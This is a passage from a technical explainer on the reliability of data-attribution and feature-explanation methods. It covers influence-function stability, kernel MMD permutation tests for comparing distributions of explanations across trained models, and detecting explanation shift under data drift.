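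In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the full training data and a second after removing every sentence they could find that contained a grammatical phenomenon or supported a fact. For the test questions that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the phenomenon or, for a fact, mentioned both of the things it connects.

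| What the model learned | Highest share of the top ten with the phenomenon or both parts of the fact |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" constructions | 86% |
| Question word order and words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These results are the best from three versions of the influence function. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, which uses a different approximation of the curvature, did best on facts. The version with no curvature correction did worst throughout. An ordinary keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time.

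The low figures aren't necessarily errors. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. The results for facts are harder to defend. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some were very short lines that probably ranked highly because the method divides each score by the size of the sentence's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many sentences that mention only one of the two things from the second model's training data, but always together with sentences that mention both, so the effect of removing only the former is unknown.

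### How stable are the rankings?

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, measured the stability of influence rankings directly. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of how a program had generated it, for instance with missing values or a misleading shortcut. They ranked the tasks by influence under different seeds and training checkpoints and compared the rankings. They then did the same for groups of tasks generated by the same mechanism.

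| Method | Rank correlation, single tasks | Rank correlation, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

TracIn adds up how well a task's gradients match the test gradient at several points in training, and TRAK uses compressed gradients. (The paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 for influence functions, a smaller gain than in its detailed results.)

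If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two rankings with a rank correlation of 0.85 share only about 57% of their top 5%. An auditor who named individual tasks from the top of the ranking would therefore name many different ones after a second run.

Grouping helps because some tasks can substitute for one another, so a model can depend on a type of task without depending on the same tasks every time. The gain is hard to interpret precisely because rank correlation also depends on the number of items. With six groups, for example, swapping two adjacent groups in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.94.

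The influence ranking still identified tasks that mattered. Removing the top-ranked 5% of tasks and retraining lowered the area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure, by 0.013, compared with 0.002 when tasks were removed at random.

Other recent results differ on how stable influence estimates are. Chen and colleagues report that their ranking of training samples for induction heads was highly consistent across random seeds. They describe the variation between seeds as randomness in the pipeline, which may not include the much larger effect of training a new model. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the results depended on which 2,000 prompts the researchers used to evaluate the model. The difference in influence between two labelled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so the choice of prompts could change which group had the higher influence.

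*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether gradient-based scores could identify the attempts responsible for a behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. For one trained model, the scores achieved 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh set of attempts from the same model, this fell to 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance. Before the researchers corrected for fluency, a simple measure of how fluent each attempt was did at least as well as any of the gradient-based scores.

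Reliability also depends on which layers are used. Large models have so many weights that researchers often calculate influence from only some of the layers. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that the middle attention layers of language models often gave more reliable estimates than the first layer, which earlier work had favoured. The paper judged reliability partly by how well the scores detected noisy training examples, without retraining.

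### When an estimate is enough

For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, an influence estimate can usually replace retraining if the removed examples have low leverage. The training loss has only one minimum, so the random seed doesn't matter. Refitting such a model is often quick, and an auditor should refit it whenever the estimate indicates that the explanation is close to reversing.

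For a neural network, I would use influence functions to choose which examples to remove and retraining to measure the effect. The influence estimate alone is enough for tasks such as finding suspicious examples for a person to inspect, since a wrong suggestion wastes only a little time. It isn't enough to support a claim that an explanation is robust, because the score could be low for a group of examples that hide one another's effects, or for a removal that leads more training runs to a different solution.

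The retraining experiments in this section tested predictions about losses, outputs or accuracy, not about feature attributions. An influence function that predicts changes in loss well might still predict changes in saliency badly. Saliency depends on the slope of the output, and two models can have nearly the same outputs but different slopes.

Retraining once with the examples and once without them isn't enough either. Suppose the gap between income's score and the debt ratio's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the influence function predicts that removing some applicants will reduce the gap by 0.02. The lender would need to train about 50 models with those applicants and 50 without them for a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors. It would also need to train models with the same number of randomly chosen applicants removed, to check that the change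 depends on which applicants are removed.

Comparing average gaps would still miss a removal that makes the explanations more varied, as in the example with two solutions. To detect that, the lender has to compare the full distributions of the two sets of explanations.

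## How does a maximum mean discrepancy test compare two sets of explanations?

A lender that trains many models before and after a change gets two sets of explanations for the same refusal. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the distributions those sets were drawn from. A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. Few researchers have yet run the full test on explanations, but the method is not limited to one kind of data.

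Suppose each explanation is a single number, the share of importance assigned to income. Under training recipe A, this share is 0.9 for half the models and 0.1 for the other half. Under recipe B, it is 0.5 for every model.

### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel k(a, b) scores the similarity of two explanations. Every kernel has a feature map φ, which turns an explanation into a list of numbers such that k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). The average of φ(a) over a distribution P is called the mean embedding of P, or μ_P. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

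MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

The feature map determines which differences the MMD can detect. With the linear kernel k(a, b) = ab, the feature map is φ(a) = a, so the mean embedding is the ordinary average. Both recipes average 0.5, so the MMD is 0. If we add the square as a second feature, φ(a) = (a, a²), recipe A's mean embedding is (0.5, 0.41) and recipe B's is (0.5, 0.25). The MMD is now 0.16 because the squares reflect the difference in spread.

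The Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), has infinitely many features:

φₙ(a) = exp(−a²/2σ²) · (a/σ)ⁿ / √(n!), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

This list includes every power of *a*. On a bounded scale such as 0 to 1, the averages of all these features determine the distribution, so two different distributions can't share a mean embedding. A kernel with this property is called characteristic, and its MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

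Nobody has to compute the infinite list, because expanding the squared distance leaves only kernel values:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. The three terms are the average similarity within the first group, within the second, and between the two.

For the two recipes, take σ = 0.4, which makes the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/0.32). Two models from recipe A agree half the time, with a similarity of 1, and are otherwise 0.8 apart, with a similarity of 0.135. Their average is 0.5677. Two models from recipe B always have a similarity of 1. A model from A and a model from B are always 0.4 apart, which gives 0.6065. The squared MMD is therefore

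0.5677 + 1 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.355

A third recipe, C, shows what the Gaussian kernel adds to the squares. Under it, 32% of models give income a share of 0, 36% give it 0.5 and 32% give it 1. Income's share has the same mean and variance as under recipe A.

| Kernel | Squared MMD, A and B | Squared MMD, A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ab | 0 | 0 |
| With squares, ab + a²b² | 0.026 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.4 | 0.355 | 0.014 |

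Only the Gaussian kernel separates A from C, and the distance is small, at 0.014. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the MMD is above zero whenever two distributions differ, but a lender might need a great many models to tell 0.014 from noise.

### Estimating it from trained models

With m explanations from one recipe and n from the other, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD by

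(1/m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each explanation to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Including it would inflate the result. If the lender trained two groups of 20 models, both with recipe A, the inflated version would average 0.043. The version above would average exactly zero, so it would sometimes come out slightly negative.

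### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.355 means little until we know what values chance produces. If both groups come from the same distribution, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the models is equally likely. Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that this property, exchangeability, is what makes the test's error rate exact. The procedure is:

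1. Choose a significance level, such as 0.05, and calculate the squared MMD for the real groups.
2. Pool all the explanations, shuffle the labels while keeping the group sizes, and calculate the squared MMD again.
3. Repeat step 2 m times, and let b be the number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the real one.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1), and conclude that the distributions differ if p is no larger than the significance level.

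The similarities only need calculating once, since each shuffle just regroups them.

The 1s are added because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/m instead makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the false positive rate would be 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the shuffles all give different groupings, none of them the original. For ordinary random shuffles, which can repeat, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

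Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) still make this mistake in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, where they define the p-value as the proportion of shuffles whose statistic exceeds the real value, which can be zero. They also offer a useful follow-up to a significant result. They remove each item in turn and record how much the test statistic falls, which identifies the items that contribute most to the difference. A lender could use the same calculation to find the models whose explanations distinguish one recipe from the other.

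### How many models does the test need?

With three models per recipe, there are only 20 ways to split six models into two labelled groups. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the MMD, so every value occurs at least twice, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. No result could be significant at the 5% level, however different the recipes are and however many times the lender shuffles. Four models per recipe give 70 splits and a minimum of 2/70 = 0.029. (Three of one and four of the other give 35 splits with no mirror images, so the minimum is also 0.029.)

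The minimum is optimistic because it requires the real split to give a larger discrepancy than every other split. The last column below counts all the splits for recipes A and B, with A's models divided evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, or two to one when there are three.

| Models per recipe | Possible splits | Smallest possible p | p for recipes A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
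| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

The p-values are higher than the minimum because some shuffles put all the 0.9s in one group and all the 0.1s in the other, which produces a larger MMD than the real recipes do. Six models per recipe are just enough to detect the difference here, even though it is very large.

### Models or images?

A researcher with three models per recipe and 1,000 images can't treat the 3,000 explanations in each group as separate observations when testing a claim about training recipes. Explanations from one model all come from the same training run, so they aren't independent draws from the recipe.

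Suppose the lender trains two models, both with recipe A, and explains 100 applications with each. Half the time, one model gives income 0.9 for every applicant and the other gives it 0.1. Shuffling the 200 explanations almost never reproduces this separation, so the test gives a tiny p-value. The two models do differ, but a lender who reads the result as a difference between recipes will be wrong half the time.

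Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, measured how much this matters. They trained five networks with different seeds to predict where a person is looking, then compared a new version of Grad-CAM with another version on 2,996 images. For each version, they deleted the highest-scored pixels and recorded how far the predicted gaze direction moved. When they deleted 10% of the pixels, the prediction moved 1.97° further with the new version than with the other. The 95% confidence interval was ±0.10° when calculated across images and ±0.58° when calculated across seeds.

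The two intervals can lead to opposite conclusions. With 80% of the pixels deleted, the older version was ahead by 0.48°. The interval across images ran from 0.42° to 0.53°, which excludes zero, but the test across seeds gave p = 0.32. These were t-tests and bootstrap intervals for average scores, not MMD tests, but the same problem affects any two-sample test. Adding images makes the estimate for these five networks more precise but doesn't show how a sixth network would perform.

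The right unit depends on the claim. The unit is a run of SHAP if the question is whether SHAP's random sampling changes the explanation of one fixed model. It is an applicant if the question is whether the explanations of a fixed model's refusals differ between younger and older applicants.

When the unit is a model, the lender can still use many applications by defining the similarity of two models f and g as an average over the same applications x:

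K(f, g) = average over x of k(E(x, f), E(x, g))

where E(x, f) is the explanation of model f at x. The resulting squared MMD is the average of the squared MMDs for the individual applications. If k is characteristic, it is zero only when the two recipes give the same distribution of explanations for every application tested. The test then shuffles whole models, keeping each model's explanations together.

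### Paired models

Explanations often come in pairs. The lender might explain each model before and after fine-tuning, or train one model with each recipe from the same initial weights. Shuffling all the labels freely would then usually hide real differences. In the original comparison, each group contains one member of every pair, so variation between pairs largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel after shuffling, because both members of a pair can land in the same group.

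The remedy is to swap labels only within pairs. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ labellings, and each has a mirror image that gives the same statistic, so five pairs can't give a p-value below 2/32 = 0.063, while six can reach 0.031. Bin Zaqy and Bent used a similar restriction on 35 networks (seven versions of an architecture, each trained with the same five seeds), shuffling results only among networks with the same seed. None of 200,000 shuffles matched the real trend, so they reported p = (0 + 1)/(200,000 + 1) ≈ 0.000005.

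### Kernel and bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel's σ, its bandwidth, sets how far apart two explanations must be before they count as dissimilar. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, stresses how strongly this choice affects the estimate. It can also reverse the conclusion of the test, as recipes A and B show with ten models each:

| σ | Squared MMD | p |
|---|---|---|
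| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.00001 |
| 0.4 | 0.355 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.76 |

A very wide Gaussian kernel is almost flat over the range of the data, so, like the linear kernel, it compares little more than the averages. It is still characteristic, but that guarantee doesn't help with ten models. If the kernel is very narrow, with σ much smaller than the ordinary variation between models, each explanation is similar only to itself, and all groupings give nearly the same discrepancy. The narrowest kernel does well in the table only because models on the same side agree exactly.

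*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that squared MMD values aren't comparable across kernels, because multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant. The second column therefore doesn't show which σ is best. The paper compares kernels by their power, which is how often the permutation test detects a real difference.

Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the pooled explanations, which is 0.4 in this example. They call this rule a heuristic, but it keeps the permutation test valid because shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled explanations or, therefore, σ. Trying several values of σ and reporting the one with the lowest p-value would make the test invalid, so a lender who wants to tune σ should do so on a separate set of models.

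### What counts as the same explanation

Attributions also need a common scale. If retraining halved every score, an MMD test on the raw scores would detect a difference even though each feature's relative importance was unchanged. Dividing each explanation's scores by the sum of their absolute values removes that difference. Normalized scores suit an applicant who reads only the relative importance of each reason, but an engineer checking whether the model has become less sensitive to its inputs needs the raw scores.

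The kernel can go further and register only what the applicant sees. Suppose a refusal notice gives just the main reason, and let k(a, b) be 1 if two explanations have the same top feature and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD then becomes

Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of models in each group that rank feature j first. If income is the main reason for 50% of one group and 80% of the other, and the debt ratio for the rest, the squared MMD is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. This kernel can't detect any change below the top of the ranking, which is the intention.

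Kernels also exist for objects that aren't lists of numbers. Gretton and colleagues used one to build the first two-sample test for graphs, and a similar kernel could compare the circuits that researchers extract from language models.

### Many features, few models

A saliency map can have 50,000 pixels, and a lab might have 20 models. Gretton and colleagues tested MMD on data with up to 2,500 dimensions and found it worked well, in one case better as dimensions were added. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that such results have misled people. If each added dimension brings a new difference between the groups, the groups become easier to tell apart. They show that in a fair comparison, where added dimensions don't increase the overall difference, the test's power falls polynomially with dimension.

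Suppose each explanation in the lender's example also contains 100 other scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across models under both recipes. These scores add about 2 to the squared distance between two explanations, while income adds at most 0.64. The median rule therefore sets σ to about 1.5. A Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per feature, so income is also compared at σ = 1.5. In the earlier table, the p-value was already 0.36 at σ = 1 without any noise from other features, so ten models per recipe would rarely be enough to detect the difference between the recipes.

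The test first loses its ability to detect differences other than those in the mean. When all the distances are nearly equal, the Gaussian kernel is close to a linear function of squared distance, and an MMD built on squared distance compares only the means. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, likewise find that the kinds of difference MMD can detect depend on the dimension and the sample size together. For images, it therefore makes sense to reduce each map to fewer numbers before testing, such as the share of importance in each region of a chest X-ray. The regions have to be chosen without looking at which group each map came from.

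### Detectable and important differences

A low p-value doesn't mean a large difference. Suppose ten models from one recipe all give income a share of 0.50, and ten from another all give it 0.51. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped separate the two values completely, so p is 0.00001. For recipes A and B, with ten models each and the same kernel, p was 0.003. The change from 0.50 to 0.51 has the smaller p-value, even though no applicant would notice it. Its squared MMD is only 0.0006, compared with 0.355 for A and B, so a report should give the distance as well as the p-value.

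A high p-value doesn't show that explanations are the same. Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test can guarantee to find every difference at a fixed sample size. In an example adapted from their proof, a lender trains 400 models once and then hands out a stored model at random each time instead of training a new one. About 62% of the time, 20 models drawn from that store would contain no repeats, and no test could tell them apart from 20 newly trained models.

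Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, address both problems by reversing the usual hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least some margin θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the distributions are closer than θ. They give two versions of the test. One uses a normal approximation, which can declare equivalence too often when the samples or the margin are small. The other uses a bootstrap, which controls that error but detects true equivalence less often.

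Choosing θ is hard because few people have an intuition for units of MMD. One way is to start from the largest tolerable change. If the lender could accept every model's income share moving from 0.50 to 0.55 but no further, θ would be about 0.12, the MMD for that shift under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.4. Liu and Gandy also propose calculating θ from the data, as the smallest margin the test could confirm with a given power. This shows what the sample can establish, but someone who knows how people will use the explanations still has to decide how much change is tolerable.

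### Other two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where the cumulative distribution at t is the share of models with a score of at most t. For recipes A and B, the largest gap is 0.5. The test needs no kernel or bandwidth, but it requires values that can be ordered, so it applies to one feature's score at a time. A lender who ran it on 30 features would have to correct for 30 chances of a false positive.

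Watson and colleagues' comparison of X-ray models was a classifier two-sample test, which measures how well a classifier can tell two groups of explanations apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, pool and shuffle the data, train on one part, and measure accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, each guess is right with probability ½. Accuracy is much easier to interpret than MMD, and the classifier can learn which features matter instead of relying on a fixed kernel. However, data used to train the classifier can't also be used for testing, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that such tests don't suit small datasets.

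The table shows the results of four tests comparing recipes A and B, with ten models each. The p-values for the first three come from permutation tests. The fourth result assumes that a classifier trained on ten of the models identifies the other ten correctly.

| Test | p |
|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 1.00 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.06 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.4 | 0.003 |
| Classifier | 0.001 |

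The classifier does best because this difference is easy to learn from ten examples. With noisier explanations it would make mistakes, and even eight correct guesses out of ten would give a p-value above 0.05. Splitting the data weakens the test less when there are many examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers from five pairs of subject areas, holding out more than 130 examples each time. Their neural network classifier detected the difference in every trial, while the standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials.

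Watson and colleagues took each set of explanations from one network applied to different images, so each comparison was between two particular networks. To test whether two training recipes differ, the classifier would have to identify which recipe produced models that were not used to train it.

In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) keep the classifier's flexibility but use its numerical score instead of counting right and wrong guesses. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' average scores on held-out data, and shuffling gives the p-value. This is close to MMD, which is the largest difference in averages that any function with norm at most 1 in the kernel's feature space can produce. In their experiments, using the score was more powerful than counting guesses. They also advise against using a general-purpose test when the possible difference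 is known. For example, if two sets of normally distributed scores could differ only in their average, a t-test would need fewer models than any of these methods.

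## What have comparisons of whole distributions of explanations found?

Researchers have rarely run a formal MMD test on two sets of explanations. Most published comparisons use a related kernel distance or a different two-sample test, or calculate MMD for something other than explanations.

*D4Explainer* (2023) comes close to a formal MMD test of explanations. It explains how a model classifies graphs, such as molecules, by generating altered graphs that the model classifies differently. The paper calculates the MMD between the altered molecules and real ones, using statistics such as the number of connections per atom, and treats a small MMD as a sign that the explanations are realistic. It doesn't run a permutation test, so readers can't tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) sets out a formal MMD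 test, but for input data rather than explanations.

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide an MMD among the variables, which could help someone interpret such a test. In an example with 20 variables, ten raised the MMD and ten lowered it. If the variables were attribution scores, the same calculation would show which features' scores account for the difference between two training recipes.

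### Hyperparameters as causes

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study to use a kernel distance on explanations. It examines how closely a saliency map follows the model's prediction. Karimi and colleagues reasoned that a hyperparameter such as the optimizer affects both, so if the map mainly reflects the prediction, a setting that changes the prediction a lot should also change the map a lot.

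They treated each hyperparameter like a treatment in a medical trial and measured its effect on the prediction and the map for a given image. Training enough networks for this would have taken a lot of computation, so they used a public collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks for each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). The networks all had the same three-layer architecture with 4,970 weights and the same random seed. They differed only in hyperparameters, including the optimizer, activation function, learning rate, weight decay and distribution of initial weights.

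These settings were drawn independently at random for the collection, so a consistent difference between networks trained with different optimizers is an effect of the optimizer, as in a randomized trial.

Subtracting one saliency map from another gives a third map, not a single number. Karimi and colleagues therefore measured the squared distance between two maps a and b in a kernel's feature space:

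k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b)

For a Gaussian kernel, k(a, a) and k(b, b) are both 1, so this kernel treatment effect is 2 − 2k(a, b). It is 0 for identical maps and approaches 2 for very different ones. The same formula was used for predictions. The relative sizes of the effects were similar across the four kernels tried (linear, polynomial, Gaussian and cosine).

The kernel treatment effect is a distance between two individual explanations. It equals the squared MMD between two distributions that each contain a single explanation, but averaging it over many pairs doesn't give the squared MMD between two groups. Recall the lender's recipe A, under which half the models give income a share of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, and recipe B, under which every model gives it 0.5. With σ = 0.4, the values are:

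| Models compared | Average of 2 − 2k(a, b) | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.865 | 0 |
| A with B | 0.787 | 0.355 |
| B with B | 0 | 0 |

The average distance between two models from recipe A is 0.865, which is larger than the average of 0.787 between a model from A and a model from B. The average distance within B is 0. The squared MMD accounts for these differences within groups by subtracting half of each group's average distance from the average distance between groups: 0.787 − 0.865/2 − 0 = 0.355. The average kernel treatment effect measures how far individual explanations move, and Karimi and colleagues did not use it as a two-sample test.

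### Do maps follow predictions more closely in accurate networks?

Karimi and colleagues compared four saliency methods with an "identity" explanation, which returns the prediction itself. It would be useless to a person, but it serves as their ideal because it changes by exactly as much as the prediction does, so the correlation between effects on the prediction and effects on the explanation is 1.

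They sorted the networks for each dataset into eight groups by accuracy, from the bottom 20% to the top 1%, and calculated the correlations within each group. None of the four methods came near the ideal, and the highest correlations were about 0.5. For gradient saliency and integrated gradients, the correlation generally rose with accuracy but fell in the top 1%.

The correlation could fall without the maps becoming worse, because the best networks make similar predictions, which leaves less variation for the maps to reflect. Suppose the effect on the map equals the effect on the prediction plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the effects on the prediction also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If their standard deviation shrinks to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.29, even though the way the map responds to the prediction hasn't changed.

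A correlation also doesn't show how the hyperparameters affect the map. They could change the prediction, which then changes the map, or change the map in ways unrelated to the prediction. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues used the fact that a saliency method needs a network, an image and a prediction to explain.

1. They calculated the correlation between the effects on predictions and the effects on maps.
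2. They shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed each map for the prediction its network had been given.
3. They calculated the correlation again. Whatever survives the shuffle doesn't depend on the network's own prediction, so the drop in correlation estimates the influence that passes through the prediction.
4. They compared this drop with the drop for the identity explanation.

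The gap between the identity explanation and the saliency methods widened as accuracy increased. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the hyperparameters' influence on the map bypassed the prediction. Karimi and colleagues find this especially concerning because people are more likely to deploy accurate models. They also note that Grad-CAM had arguably passed an earlier randomization test.

### Is the identity explanation a fair ideal?

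The widening gap could partly come from the shuffle. If the saliency methods use only the predicted class, shuffling has little effect when most networks predict the same class. In the top group for handwritten digits, accuracy is at least 97%, so two networks must agree on at least 94% of images on average, and most maps would stay the same after the shuffle. The identity explanation would still change if it returned the full list of class probabilities, so the gap would grow with accuracy even if the maps were just as faithful.

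The ideal also penalizes some correct explanations. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. At the input (1, 1), both output 1, but the correct saliency is (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The correct explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, which lowers the correlation.

The reverse can happen because Karimi and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and set negative scores to zero. If a new hyperparameter doubled every weight in a linear model, the output would double but the rescaled map would stay the same. A faithful method can therefore have a low correlation, and Karimi and colleagues warn against endorsing a method based on this measure alone.

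Sorting by accuracy also makes the study less like a randomized trial. A network with a poor learning rate probably needed good values for its other settings to reach the top group, so the hyperparameters are no longer independent within that group. Karimi and colleagues discuss this problem and describe their separation of the two paths as an approximation.

The networks are also very different from the ones people deploy. Even the top 1% reached only 50% to 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the model that Kiourti and colleagues trained to be bad. The study gives good evidence that hyperparameters can change saliency maps without a matching change in the prediction, but much weaker evidence about how large, accurate networks behave.

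### Explanation shift

A lender with a single deployed model may want to know whether the model's explanations change when the applicants change. The lender may not know for years who will repay, so it can't directly measure the model's accuracy on new applicants. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the distribution of SHAP values for new data with the distribution for old data. The model stays fixed, so each distribution is over applicants rather than training runs.

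Their main example is a change in the data that tests on individual features can't detect. They drew 50,000 pairs of values from two independent normal distributions and trained boosted trees to predict the product x₁x₂ plus a little noise. They then drew 50,000 new pairs, keeping each feature's distribution the same but giving the two features a correlation of 0.2, and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature.

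| Values compared | p for x₁ | p for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| SHAP values | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

A test on either feature's Shapley values detects the change in how the two features occur together, because the features interact. If the model has learned the product exactly and SHAP fills in missing features from the old data, each feature's Shapley value is ½x₁x₂. The new correlation makes x₁ and x₂ more likely to have the same sign, so the share of positive Shapley values rises from 50% to about 56%.

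The change in this example could also be detected without explanations. The two Shapley values add up to the prediction, so a test on the predictions would detect it. So would checking the correlation between the inputs, which has a standard error of only about 0.0045 with this much data.

The advantage also disappears for a linear model with ordinary Shapley values. The score for x₁ is then a₁(x₁ − μ₁), where a₁ is the coefficient and μ₁ is the average of x₁. This score doesn't depend on x₂, so single-feature tests miss a new correlation in the scores just as they do in the inputs. The paper's linear example works only because it uses a different rule, predicting missing features from the known ones. Under that rule, a new correlation changes an applicant's explanation even when the model and the applicant's data stay the same.

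Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Explanation Shift*, give two other cases that help to show when explanations are useful:

- **An unused feature changes.** The average of x₃ rises by 1, but the outcome doesn't depend on x₃. An input test raises an alarm, while tests on the predictions and SHAP values don't.
- **Two changes cancel out.** The model outputs x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the SHAP values change.

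If the baseline stays fixed, any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the joint distribution of SHAP values, because the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The joint distribution can also change when the distribution of predictions doesn't, as with the swapped ranges. Explanations therefore contain more information than predictions, but a test may need more data to use it.

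### How well did the detector compare with simpler tests?

For their main detector, Mougan and colleagues replaced the separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a classifier two-sample test. They trained a logistic regression to tell old SHAP values from new ones and measured its area under the ROC curve (AUC) on held-out data. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. The classifier's coefficients show which features' explanations changed.

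*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher, compared this detector with several others. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two artificial features. Another trained boosted trees on census income data without one ethnic group, then gradually added that group to the new data. The table gives the correlation between each detector's output and the size of the change.

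| Detector | Artificial data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Change in feature-importance ranking | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 |

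On the artificial data, the SHAP detector was far better than the input tests but only slightly better than the best prediction tests. On the census data, the simplest input test did just as well as the SHAP detector. The score is also a limited measure of performance, because it measures how closely the output follows a straight line as the change grows, not how much the output rises. A detector whose output rose from 0.500 to 0.501 in perfect proportion to the change would score 1, even though the rise would be too small to use as an alarm.

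The input classifier may have done badly on the artificial data because it was too simple. A logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ detects differences in their averages, which a new correlation doesn't change. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on pairs of inputs could detect the correlation, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

The SHAP detector's clearest advantage over an input test is that its output depends on the model. When Mougan Navarro explained decision trees with only one or two levels, the explanations barely changed for a new group of people. Deeper trees used more of the information that differed between the groups, and their explanations changed more, whereas an input test would give the same result for every tree.

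The detector can also suggest where to look for the cause. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone was employed, then applied it to 2018 data. The detector's AUC was below 0.60 for most states, but Puerto Rico stood out, mainly because of the scores for citizenship and military service.

None of these tests can detect a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome if the features stay the same. Suppose a recession makes applicants with a given income and debt ratio more likely to default. The old model still gives them the same predictions and explanations, so the SHAP distribution doesn't change even though the model's accuracy falls. The 2022 paper presents explanation shift as a better indicator of falling performance. The 2023 paper claims only that it indicates changes in the model's behavior, and acknowledges that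 the method can't predict a loss of accuracy without further assumptions.

### Can explanations change before a model fails?

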